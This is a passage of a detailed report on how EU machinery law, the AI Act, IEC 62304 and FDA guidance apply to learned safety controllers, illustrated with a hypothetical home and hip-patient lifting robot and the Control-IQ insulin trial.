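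The robot's mobility could also bring it under item 6. As Mahler explains, a machine that travels autonomously must either stay within a set zone or be able to detect obstacles. A living room has no fenced zone, so the base has to detect obstacles, such as a grandchild on the floor. The manufacturer can use a laser scanner and a bumper, or it can train a network to find people in camera images. A trained person detector that stops the wheels clearly performs a safety function, so whether item 6 applies depends on whether the detector's behaviour is self-evolving.

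### Two readings of "self-evolving"

On the narrow reading, a system is self-evolving only if it can keep learning after sale. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing companies, adopts this reading in *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026). It concludes that the Regulation's machine learning rules do not cover fully trained systems, which it considers especially important in practice.

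On the broad reading, any model whose behaviour comes from training is self-evolving, even if its parameters never change again. Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues for this reading. It acknowledges that the vast majority of AI systems in use have fixed parameters, but attributes the danger to how machine learning produces behaviour, not to when the learning happens.

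Both readings have some support in the text. "Self-evolving" ordinarily suggests something that is still changing. Items 5 and 6 also mention self-evolving behaviour and machine learning separately, and *Control systems in the new regulation*, a French engineering reference from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats them as distinct properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning".

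The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, offer more support for the broad reading. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of these systems. A frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". This exclusion only partly fits a frozen detector, which can no longer learn, because nobody programmed its rules for recognising a child. INRS, the French occupational safety institute, calls this "learned automation", because an algorithm derives the control program from examples.

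*Guide pratique sur la notion d’IA* (2025), from UNM, the French standards body for mechanical engineering, points out that the wording also varies within the Regulation. Annex I refers to self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning, whereas the design rules in Annex III refer to self-evolving "behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy, without mentioning machine learning. A system could conceivably fall under one formulation and not the other.

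Both companies had reasons to favor their own readings. Intertek sells testing services and would gain customers from the broad reading. TÜV AI.Lab's owners would also gain customers from the broad reading, which makes its narrow reading more credible. But the narrow reading supported TÜV AI.Lab's argument that machinery law leaves most AI uncovered and that the AI Act should therefore continue to apply directly.

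The narrow reading is more natural on the wording alone, but its result is strange. A notified body would have to assess a detector that adjusts itself slightly in each home, but not a frozen detector built into the robot, even if the frozen one had the same blind spot in all 10,000 homes.

| How the manufacturer sells the frozen person detector | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Built into its own robot | Item 6 applies, so a notified body assesses the detector | Neither item applies, so the manufacturer assesses it |
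| Separately, as a safety component | Item 5 applies, so a notified body assesses it | Part B covers devices that detect people, so a notified body assesses it unless harmonised standards cover it fully |

The choice of reading therefore matters most to a manufacturer that builds its own detector. If it relies on the narrow reading and the authorities later adopt the broad one, it will have sold robots without a compulsory assessment. If it relies on the broad reading and the authorities later adopt the narrow one, it will have paid for an assessment it didn't need, which is generally the cheaper mistake.

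### What the notified body examines

The notified bodies have agreed that under item 6 they will assess only the embedded system, not the complete machine, according to *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery. The agreement follows the wording of item 6, which applies "in respect only of those systems". The Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, endorsed it in November 2025.

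The manufacturer remains responsible for showing that the detector and the rest of the robot work together. Suppose the detector needs 0.2 seconds to recognise a child and the robot then needs 0.5 seconds to stop. A child running towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres in those 0.7 seconds. A detector that reliably finds children one metre away could therefore pass its own assessment, even though the child would reach this robot before it stopped.

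Certificates are valid for five years from the date of issue, but manufacturers can use them only from 20 January 2027. A certificate issued in December 2026 will be usable for a few weeks less than five years.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could settle the meaning of "self-evolving" in practice, although it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running summary by a company that sells machine safety software, tracks the guide's progress up to 11 November 2026. On 5 November the Machinery Expert Group endorsed the chapters on cybersecurity, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines, but not the chapter on AI safety functions. The drafting group had reported in October that the AI chapter needed further coordination and did not yet have the group's full approval, even though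 the experts had made AI one of two priorities in April. The Commission still expected to publish the guide before the end of the year.

### Technical reports on AI in safety functions

The Regulation doesn't explain how to judge a learned detector, even when a notified body must assess one, and performance levels don't measure how well it detects. ISO and the IEC addressed this problem in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. The report first sorts AI by its role, into what it calls usage levels.

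| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the home robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | Person detector that stops the wheels |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | Network that checks the force sensor for signs of wear |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development | Program that suggests test cases for the force limiter |
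| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Network whose strong pulls make the limiter act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough not to affect it | Network that recognises spoken greetings |

The report then sorts the technology into three classes by how well engineers can verify it. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might qualify. Existing standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gaps. For Class III, they know of no adequate set of methods. A person detector with frozen parameters would probably belong in Class II if its manufacturer could define the conditions of use narrowly and test them thoroughly.

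This scheme avoids the dispute over "self-evolving". The person detector is at level A1 whether or not it continues to learn, because it controls when the wheels stop. Continual learning matters at the next step, because it makes the technology harder to verify and could move the technology from Class II to Class III.

The scheme also separates cases that the Regulation treats alike. A lifting network behind a conventional force limiter is outside items 5 and 6, but the scheme puts it at level C rather than D because the limiter must work each time the network commands an excessive pull. An engineer who follows the report has to consider how often the network does this.

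TR 5469 is guidance only, but ISO and the IEC have been developing a technical specification from it, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The drafts build on TR 5469's classification and include parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples. The specification could give notified bodies a common basis for their questions, but following it would not give manufacturers a presumption of conformity in the EU unless the specification became a harmonised standard.

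### Machinery's move within the AI Act

Annex I of the AI Act determines how the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to regulated products. If a product falls under a law listed in Section A of the annex, the requirements apply directly, alongside that law. If the law is listed in Section B, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU must write corresponding requirements into the product law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

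The Commission is due to add the replacement requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. It will do this through delegated acts, which are amendments it makes under powers from Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if it extends the period. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the acts have to reflect requirements including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

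If the new requirements apply before matching machinery standards exist, a manufacturer may follow the harmonised standards or common specifications for the AI Act. Authorities will then presume that its high-risk AI also meets the machinery requirements. This interim arrangement is useful only once those AI Act documents exist, and the EU gave their late preparation as a reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

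Supporters of the move wanted to end duplication. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer need separate conformity assessments for a safety component under the AI Act and for the complete machine under machinery law. Mahler had already found an awkward overlap in the rules on records. The AI Act requires logs of "events" to be kept for at least six months, whereas the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for a year.

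TÜV AI.Lab opposed removing products from the AI Act's direct scope. It examined twelve areas of EU product law and found partial AI-specific requirements in one, machinery, and none in the other eleven. It argued that one law should deal with the risks of poor training data and weak human oversight because they are much the same in a lift, a toy or a medical device. It predicted that separate rules for each sector would take effect in the early to mid 2030s at the earliest.

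TÜV AI.Lab raised this objection in March 2026, when Parliament wanted to move all twelve areas without a firm duty to replace the lost requirements. The final law moved only machinery and set a deadline for replacing them. It also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so under the legal schedule machinery will not get its requirements later than those products. The objection now applies mainly if the Commission misses its deadline, because machinery would then be the one sector without high-risk AI requirements.

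The move does not solve the frozen-detector problem. AI in a product is high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. For learned safety functions in machinery, that requirement comes mainly from items 5 and 6. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector built into the robot could be exempt from both notified-body assessment and the new 2028 requirements.

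Medical devices remain in Section A, so if the manufacturer sells the robot to hip patients and medical device law requires a notified body, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply directly from 2 August 2028, in addition to the Medical Device Regulation. The same network may fall under only one law in a robot sold for home use. The Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where the product law already gives equal or better protection, but must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It may find few such cases for medical devices, because TÜV AI.Lab found no mention of AI in the Medical Device Regulation, only general requirements for software.

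### Is a home robot a household appliance?

Article 2 excludes household appliances covered by low-voltage or radio equipment law from all of the machinery rules. The home robot is for domestic use, and if it has Wi-Fi it is radio equipment. Whether the exclusion applies then depends on whether the robot is a "household appliance", a term the Regulation does not define.

The recitals give washing machines as an example of an excluded household appliance. The Commission's guide to the 2006 Machinery Directive, which has a similar exclusion, describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking. That description does not cover pulling a person to her feet. The exclusion also does not apply to electrically operated furniture, so a motorised armchair that tilts to help its user stand remains under machinery law. It would be odd if a mobile robot that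 did the same job with a stronger and less predictable arm were exempt. The manufacturer should assume that the Regulation applies.

A humanoid robot for cleaning, laundry and cooking is a harder case, because these are all housekeeping tasks and its manufacturer could argue that it is just a versatile household appliance. If the argument succeeded, the limits on task and movement space, the logging rules, and items 5 and 6 would not apply. The robot would fall under the Radio Equipment Directive, which sets general safety objectives but, according to TÜV AI.Lab, does not mention AI. A court might well reject the argument for a machine heavy enough to injure someone by falling on them. The argument would be weaker still if the instructions also listed helping people stand up as a use, since no household appliance does that.

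## Software development requirements in IEC 62304

If the manufacturer sells the robot for patients recovering from hip operations, IEC 62304 applies to its software. The standard lists the work a manufacturer must do and record while developing software, and it requires more of that work where a failure could cause a worse injury. It sets no limit on the robot's force or its network's error rate.

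### Assuming that the software will fail

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 stated that there was no agreed way to calculate the probability of software failures with traditional statistics. Engineers can measure how often switches wear out, but a programming error causes harm only when a particular input triggers it. The standard required manufacturers to assume a failure probability of 100 per cent, so the severity of the possible injury alone determined how strict the development process had to be.

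Some auditors applied this assumption to the whole risk analysis, which would make almost any software-only device look unacceptably dangerous. The Johner Institute quotes Georg Heidenreich, who followed the working group's discussions, as saying that the assumption applies only to the choice of safety class. The 2015 amendment makes this explicit.

Suppose one early pull in 50 makes a hip patient fall. To choose the safety class, the manufacturer assumes that the network does pull early and considers what a fall could do to a hip that was recently operated on. In the risk analysis, the manufacturer may use the misreading rate from the earlier example, one in 2,000 lifts, if it has evidence for that figure. The probability of a fall is then 1/2,000 × 1/50, or one in 100,000 lifts. A patient who stands up ten times a day would fall about once in 27 years, but a fleet of 10,000 robots used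 at the same rate would cause about one fall a day.

Learned controllers don't fit the standard's premise very well. Their developers routinely count errors on a sample of cases, so they usually have an estimated failure rate, although it may not hold for real patients. What counts as a failure is also less clear. The 2006 wording referred to software "not behaving in accordance with its specification", and no specification describes every patient who is ready to stand. A cautious manufacturer would treat any pull before the patient is ready as a failure.

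### Classes A, B and C

Under the 2015 wording, software is in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the risk is acceptable after accounting for protective measures outside the software. If the risk is still unacceptable, the software is in class B if the possible injury is not serious and class C if it is serious or fatal. Software is in class C until the manufacturer classifies it.

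The Johner Institute objects that classes B and C describe products with unacceptable risks, which manufacturers generally may not sell. The definitions make more sense if the manufacturer imagines that the software has failed and asks how badly someone could be hurt with only the remaining protections in place. The finished product's risk must still be acceptable.

Protection outside the software can still be part of the product, such as a mechanical stop, a motor that cannot exceed a certain speed, or a second software system that runs on its own hardware and intervenes when the first fails. A monitor inside the same software system may reduce the risk, but it does not lower the software's safety class.

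The home robot's force limiter has its own processor, so it counts as an external risk control. The lifting software remains in class C, however, because the limiter can't stop a moderate pull at the wrong moment. The manufacturer might reach class B by restricting the robot to clinics where a physiotherapist holds a safety belt around the patient throughout the lift. It would then have to show that physiotherapists hold the belt properly and react in time, which usually requires usability tests.

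A manufacturer can also put parts of the software in different classes if it shows that the parts are sufficiently independent. Software that recognises spoken greetings might be in class A if it runs on a separate processor and cannot send commands to the arm. The whole system takes the highest class among its parts.

### Taking the lifting network through the steps

The software safety class determines which steps the manufacturer must document. Class C mainly adds detailed design. The 2015 amendment extended system testing to class A.

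| Step | Classes | What the manufacturer can do for the lifting network |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A, B, C | Plan data collection and training along with the programming |
| Software requirements | A, B, C | Set a maximum rate of early pulls, but not describe every patient who is ready |
| Architecture | B, C | Show the network as one component with defined inputs and outputs |
| Detailed design | C | Describe the layers, but not explain individual parameter values |
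| Unit verification | B, C | Check that the network's arithmetic is correct |
| Integration testing | B, C | Check that the camera, network and motors work together |
| System testing | A, B, C | Test lifts with a sample of people, chairs and rooms |
| Release | A, B, C | Record exactly which code and parameters go into the product |

These steps apply even if the manufacturer calls the parameters data. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) defines a software item as any identifiable part of a computer program, including "control data". The parameters seem to fit this definition because they determine which commands the program sends to the motors.

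The first difficulty is writing the requirements. The manufacturer can't list every sign that a patient is ready, but it can require that, for a stated group of patients, the robot pull early in no more than one lift in 2,000. This requirement can be tested over many lifts, but it doesn't determine the right response to any particular image. The controller learns that from the recordings of carers during training, so the recordings serve partly as a specification, although nobody has reviewed them as one.

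The architecture requirement is easier to meet, because an engineer can draw the camera, the network, the force limiter and the motors as separate components and specify what passes between them. The drawing is useful because it shows whether the limiter has its own sensor. But it doesn't divide the network itself into components. A conventional program might have one module that measures how far the patient leans and another that decides when to pull, whereas in the network both functions may be spread over the same parameters.

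Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer decides how finely to divide software into units, so a unit can be the whole network or a single layer. Either way, a tester can confirm that the software multiplies and adds correctly. For class C software, the standard also requires acceptance criteria, where appropriate, for matters such as fault handling and boundary conditions. A boundary test would have revealed the jump in the toy controller's pull, but in a real network nobody knows where all the boundaries are.

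Code coverage is also much less informative for a neural network. This common measure of how thorough tests are records the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. The Johner Institute cites an analysis of open-source Java projects suggesting that tests covering 80 per cent of statements find about 70 per cent of defects. A typical network, however, runs the same statements for every image, so one photograph of an empty chair can produce 100 per cent coverage of its code without showing how the robot responds to a patient in a dark dressing gown.

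Traceability means that a reader can follow each hazard to a requirement, then to the software that implements it and the test that checks it. The force limiter's requirement traces to a few lines of code and the tests at 149 and 151 newtons, whereas every requirement about the network's timing or posture traces to the same file of parameters. The records still show which tests the manufacturer ran for each hazard. However, an engineer cannot use them to identify which parameters to correct after an early pull, and retraining the network to fix that error may change its behaviour in other situations.

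### Third-party libraries and pretrained weights

IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for generally available software not developed for the medical device, and for older software without adequate development records. Manufacturers may use SOUP, but they must record its name, supplier and version. In classes B and C, they must also state what it has to do and what hardware and software it needs. If a failure of the SOUP could contribute to a hazardous situation, they must check the supplier's published list of known errors.

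These rules work reasonably well for a mathematics library. If its supplier reports that version 4.2 sometimes returns a wrong result when two calculations run at once, an engineer can check whether the robot ever runs two at once. The manufacturer can then install a corrected version or avoid the function.

If the manufacturer starts with a public vision network and trains it further on its own recordings, the downloaded parameters (pretrained weights) appear to be software of unknown provenance (SOUP), because they are generally available and were not made for a medical device. Their publisher may give a version number and average test scores, but is unlikely to list the clothes and chairs that cause the network to make errors. The absence of known errors is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a widely used software library.

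Further training makes the classification harder. Because the manufacturer has changed the parameters, the result is no longer the publicly available network, but much of its behaviour may still come from training that the manufacturer can't inspect. The sensible course is to record the original as SOUP and test the final network as the manufacturer's own software. Under the amendment, a manufacturer cannot declare the device's whole software system to be SOUP.

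### What a reviewer learns from a complete file

An assessor determines compliance with IEC 62304 by inspecting the required documents, including the risk management file, and by assessing the manufacturer's processes, activities and tasks. The manufacturer may choose the format of the documents and the development methods.

A reviewer can learn from a complete file for the hip robot which hazards the manufacturer considered, which version it released, what tests it ran and which errors it knew about. She can also check that the limiter is independent of the network and that somebody resolved or consciously accepted each failed test. Without this information, she wouldn't know whether the manufacturer tested the network that patients will use.

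A reviewer may not know how often a robot will pull too early, even when its manufacturer has followed IEC 62304. Two manufacturers could have identical code, plans and procedures, but one might have trained its network on 5,000 recordings of frail patients and the other on 200 recordings of healthy volunteers. Both could complete every step in IEC 62304, which has no criterion for preferring the first set of recordings. The reviewer might well notice the difference, but she would need other standards or her own judgement to decide how much it matters.

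IEC 62304 deals with a learned controller's poor decisions better once someone has noticed them. Its definition of an anomaly includes departures from "someone's perceptions or experiences", as well as from written requirements. If a physiotherapist thinks the robot pulls too soon, that counts as an anomaly even if the software meets its specification. The manufacturer must investigate such problems and look for trends in the reports.

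### Is a good process evidence of safety?

Critics of process standards argue that patients are exposed to the product, not the process that produced it. Two teams can follow the same steps with very different skill, and nobody has reliably shown that a given set of steps leads to a given failure rate. Engineers typically specify the safety integrity of a whole system in numbers such as failure rates (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010, *Software safety*), but a record of completed reviews doesn't supply such a number.

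The Johner Institute roughly estimates that new software is likely to fail in no more than one use in 100 if the manufacturer follows good practice and its tests cover nearly all the relevant code. It expects established software to fail at most a tenth as often. For a robot that performs ten lifts a day, one in 100 could still mean a failure every ten days. Civil aviation requires failure rates as low as one per billion operating hours, which manufacturers usually reach only with additional hardware measures such as redundancy.

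The usual reply is that testing alone is not enough either. In *IEC 62304 Ed. 2*, Värri, Kranz-Zuppan and de la Cruz give the example of the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine. Weaknesses in its software development left programming errors undetected, and the machine gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents, in which three patients died. Tests can miss errors that appear only under rare conditions, and a careful development process can prevent some of those errors or expose them in review.

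This reply is persuasive for the ordinary code around a network. If a programmer swaps the left and right camera images, or a technician installs last month's parameters, a good process provides several chances to catch the mistake. The reply is less persuasive for the network itself, because reviewers can't find a missing case by reading the parameters. They can review the training data and the test plan, but IEC 62304 contains little about the quality of either. A learned controller therefore still needs the process, but the argument for its safety has to depend more on test results than it would for conventional software.

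The Johner Institute recommends working to class C whatever the software's formal class. It calls IEC 62304 "the lower limit of non-professionalism", not best practice.

### What the second edition would change

The draft second edition replaces the three classes with two "software process rigour levels". Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II to classes B and C. According to Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, software qualifies for level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. Kaestner has worked on the standard since 2013, but stresses that he is one of about 70 experts on the project and that the wording may change.

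The draft also modifies the 100 per cent assumption. Manufacturers would have to assume that the software contains defects, but could argue that those defects rarely lead to failures. If they couldn't quantify how rarely, they would have to assume the highest probability level.

For the hip robot, this could make the error rate part of the argument about how strict the process has to be. The manufacturer might claim that one fall in 100,000 lifts is "very unlikely" and that level I is enough. A regulator who considers the whole fleet, in which there is a fall every day, would probably disagree. Using test results to justify a lighter process for the software being tested is also somewhat circular. The annex meant to explain "unlikely" and "negligible harm" will therefore matter a great deal, and the drafting team was still putting much of its effort into it.

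Both levels would require an architecture, a record of the verification methods and a statement of how independent the verification was. Level II would also require static code review, which examines code without running it. The Johner Institute reports that German committee members are discussing whether manufacturers could use their development plans to reintroduce, in effect, classes B and C within level II.

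Kaestner explained in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the draft would require manufacturers to control whatever they need to recreate the software. This might mean the source code and compiler for conventional software, while for the lifting network it would presumably include the recordings, simulator, scoring rule and training settings. Even with all of these, retraining might not produce exactly the same parameters.

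The second edition's wider scope covers "health software" and expressly includes software with machine learning. But IEC's scope text excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI software. The network's response to a dark dressing gown, which nobody programmed, could reasonably count as emergent. The second edition would therefore apply to the network but would not establish whether it responds well enough.

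The plans for an AI development life cycle have shrunk. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) described AI process planning with specific development life cycle phases, and Kaestner and Furlong's slides still listed planning requirements along with an annex. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports, citing a July account by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, that the AI material is now in an informative annex with no new mandatory requirements. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with Kaestner's statement that AI will deliberately be a small part of the standard.

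### Publication dates and the failed revision

Forecasts that the second edition will be published in 2028 or 2029 are much more credible than the August 2026 date announced by several trade pages. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gave 12 August as the publication date and 22 May as the start of the final draft stage, and MedDeviceGuide also expected publication by August. But IEC's *Health software*, the committee's own project entry for the new edition, showed it at the committee draft stage in spring 2026, with another committee draft due on 29 May. That draft was late, and the project must then pass a committee draft for vote and a final draft.

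Even those dates are uncertain, as the previous attempt shows. In October 2014, a joint team from an IEC subcommittee on medical electrical equipment and an ISO committee on health informatics restarted work, aiming for one standard to cover medical devices and other health software, including hospital record systems and health apps. In 2019 Värri and colleagues, members of the team, reported that the latest draft dealt with about 95 per cent of the comments in ways stakeholders agreed to.

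The draft of a new edition passed its vote in IEC but failed in ISO and in CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, according to an officers' note in the 2021 draft, which iTeh Standards' *Health software* reproduces. The team revised the text and sent it out for another vote from January to March 2021, but the project ended without a new edition. Kaestner attributes the failure to a lack of consensus among key stakeholders.

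The officers' note records the votes but not the reasons for them. The wide scope probably contributed to the earlier failure, since makers of dialysis machines and of hospital record systems had to accept the same process. The current project keeps that scope, so the disagreement could return. Its team is following a design specification from the earlier work and is reluctant to depart from it, partly to avoid another failure. The 2021 draft also used almost the same words as the current one to exclude AI data quality and the validation of emergent behaviour.

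### Standards for data and machine learning risks

Other documents cover some of what IEC 62304 leaves out. *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (IEC PAS 63621) provides a framework for managing the data in such devices. IEC published it in March 2026 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. Data suppliers can use it too, which helps if the robot's manufacturer buys its recordings from a hospital. IEC 63450, a separate standard on testing these devices, was still a draft that summer.

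The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators working towards common approaches, issued a draft framework in April 2026. The forum's documents bind manufacturers only if a national regulator adopts them.

IEC 62304 currently requires manufacturers to follow ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices. ISO 14971 requires them to assess risks and keep checking their conclusions against experience from production and use. The second edition of IEC 62304 would no longer make ISO 14971 mandatory, because its wider scope includes products that are not medical devices.

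ISO/TS 24971-2 explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. IEC's project record, *Medical devices*, shows approval for publication on 5 June 2026 and a publication entry dated 17 July. The hip robot's manufacturer can use the technical specification for the lifting network, for example to consider how unrepresentative recordings could lead to a fall.

The guidance excludes large language models and generative AI. If the manufacturer adds a language model that turns "help me up, but mind my left side" into instructions for the arm, ISO 14971 still applies to the whole robot. The manufacturer must therefore assess what happens if the model confuses left and right, but without the specific guidance available for the lifting network.

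## Test evidence for learned medical controllers

The hip robot's manufacturer has to measure how often the robot will pull too early, because following IEC 62304 does not establish that rate. Medical regulators accept measured performance where nobody can write a full specification. They expect the measurements to come from patients or data kept out of training, to match the stated use, and to include the uncertainty and separate results for different groups of patients.

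### The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what a manufacturer should submit for a device that uses AI. It is still a draft almost two years after publication. The FDA had earlier put the final version on its B-list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The draft draws on the agency's reviews of earlier devices, so it is a reasonable guide to reviewers' questions even though the FDA labels it "not for implementation".

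The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the developers and generally collecting it at different sites from the training data. If most of the unsteady patients in the hip robot's training recordings came from one ward with green chairs, the network might learn to treat a green chair as a sign of unsteadiness. It would do well with new patients on that ward and badly elsewhere. The agency suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for a clinical test.

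It also calls for confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved a result. If the hip robot pulls early six times in 12,000 lifts, the measured rate is one in 2,000, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about one in 5,400 to one in 920. A manufacturer that has promised no more than one early pull in 2,000 lifts has not yet shown that the robot meets that limit.

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the device works badly. If five of the six early pulls happened in the 1,000 lifts by patients under 1.5 metres tall, their rate is one in 200, compared with one in 11,000 for everyone else. The FDA's suggested subgroups include sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, test site and equipment. A manufacturer needs enough patients for a statistically firm result only in subgroups it makes a specific claim about. For the others, the agency asks for "reasonable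 numbers". Public reporting has been poor. Xtalks cites a review in which only 3.6 per cent of AI device approvals reported race or ethnicity.

Reviewers also need to know which version of the network the manufacturer tested. If the manufacturer retrains the network after seeing the six early pulls and then repeats the test on the same recordings, the second result will probably overstate how well the network performs.

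The FDA may want to see whether a doctor does better with advisory software than without it, but for more autonomous devices, the software's own performance matters more. The hip robot is one of these, because it issues 50 commands a second and no physiotherapist can approve each one. A network that matches recorded lifts well on a computer may still lift people badly, because the patient reacts to every pull, so the manufacturer has to test the robot with patients.

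### Devices that sense and act

Few authorised AI devices act on a patient in this way. According to a vendor's press release, PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), the FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including 295 that year. Roughly three-quarters are radiology products, most of which read, measure or improve images. The FDA's public list gives each device's medical specialty but not whether it controls a treatment, so there is no official count of those that do.

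There is more experience with closed-loop devices in general, whether or not they use AI. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is final guidance on devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment in response, such as anaesthesia machines that respond to brain activity and ventilators that respond to blood oxygen. The hip robot probably falls outside the definition because it controls a movement rather than a bodily variable such as blood pressure. But its manufacturer faces much the same testing problem, because the patient's response to one action changes the input to the next.

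The FDA groups the hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or the user. Patients differ from one another, and the same patient may respond differently after a meal or another drug. Sensors drift and pumps lag behind their commands. Users may trust the automation too much, or lose the skill to take over from it. The agency recommends testing the finished device against combinations of these problems under worst-case conditions.

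Manufacturers cannot feasibly test every combination on people, so they can use simulated patients. In one arrangement, the real device runs against a computer model that supplies the sensor signals and responds to each dose. The FDA wants evidence that the model predicts real responses, checked against data not used to build it. It also notes that the patient model used for evaluation will generally differ from the one used for design. That difference matters especially for learned controllers, because if the hip robot's network was trained on simulated patients who never stiffen, testing it with the same simulator would not reveal that it handles stiff patients badly.

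In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the model, the training process and the patients the data came from, but says that it does not intend to give specific recommendations on machine learning. It advises manufacturers to discuss their test plans with the agency instead.

The FDA may eventually tie its demands to how independently a device acts. In August 2026, it requested comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach as competency-based. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the framework considers a device's independence and how serious a wrong output would be. An automated insulin controller would rank high on both, although most such controllers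 don't use generative AI.

### Rules for automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The controller can't withdraw a dose once the pump has delivered it, and too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

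In December 2019, the FDA authorised Control-IQ, a controller made by Tandem Diabetes Care, and created a new device category for it. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists the category's special controls, which are binding requirements. Later manufacturers can use a shorter route to market by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but must meet the same controls.

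The manufacturer must supply clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic situations. The label must warn against use in children unless data or other information show that the device is safe for them. A separate study must show that intended users can operate the device safely. The controller may use only glucose sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative. It must also keep a record of its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. If the FDA considers it necessary, the manufacturer must collect data after the device is on sale to look for rare harms.

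None of these controls depends on whether the dosing algorithm is learned, and none sets a maximum failure rate. The phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA" appears throughout, which leaves the agency to judge how much evidence is enough. MobiHealthNews reported that the FDA had assessed Control-IQ for reliability but still warned, when authorising it, that wrong or delayed doses could occur.

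### The Control-IQ trial

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues reported the main trial of Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They randomly assigned 112 people to the controller and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor without closed-loop control. The participants were at least 14 years old, and all 168 completed the six months.

The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. It rose from 61 to 71 per cent with Control-IQ and stayed at 59 per cent in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 14), or more than two and a half extra hours a day in the target range. Time below 70 also fell, by 0.88 percentage points relative to the comparison group, so the controller did not increase time in range by giving more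 insulin and accepting more lows.

This is strong evidence of benefit but much weaker evidence about rare harm. Nobody in either group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. However, 112 people followed for half a year add up to only 56 patient-years, so the true rate of these episodes could still be as high as 5.4 per 100 patient-years. One person in the Control-IQ group developed ketoacidosis.

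The results also applied only to the people and product in the trial. *A Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (Breton and colleagues, 2020) separately tested the system in 101 children aged 6 to 13. Good results in adults would not have shown that the system worked in children, because children need smaller doses and their activity is less predictable.

### How much of the dosing is learned

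Engineers designed Control-IQ's algorithm by hand. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the background insulin using formulas and the patient's settings. If it predicts a value below 70 mg/dL, it stops the background insulin. If it predicts a value above 180 mg/dL, it can add a correction dose, at most once an hour. It is a hybrid system, so the user still has to enter meals.

Other controllers adapt more, such as the Omnipod 5 algorithm, which updates its estimate of the user's daily insulin needs when the user changes the pump, about every three days. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of this algorithm in December 2025 under the same special controls. This adaptation resembles that of the home robot that learns one force multiplier for each user, and engineers can test both in the same way.

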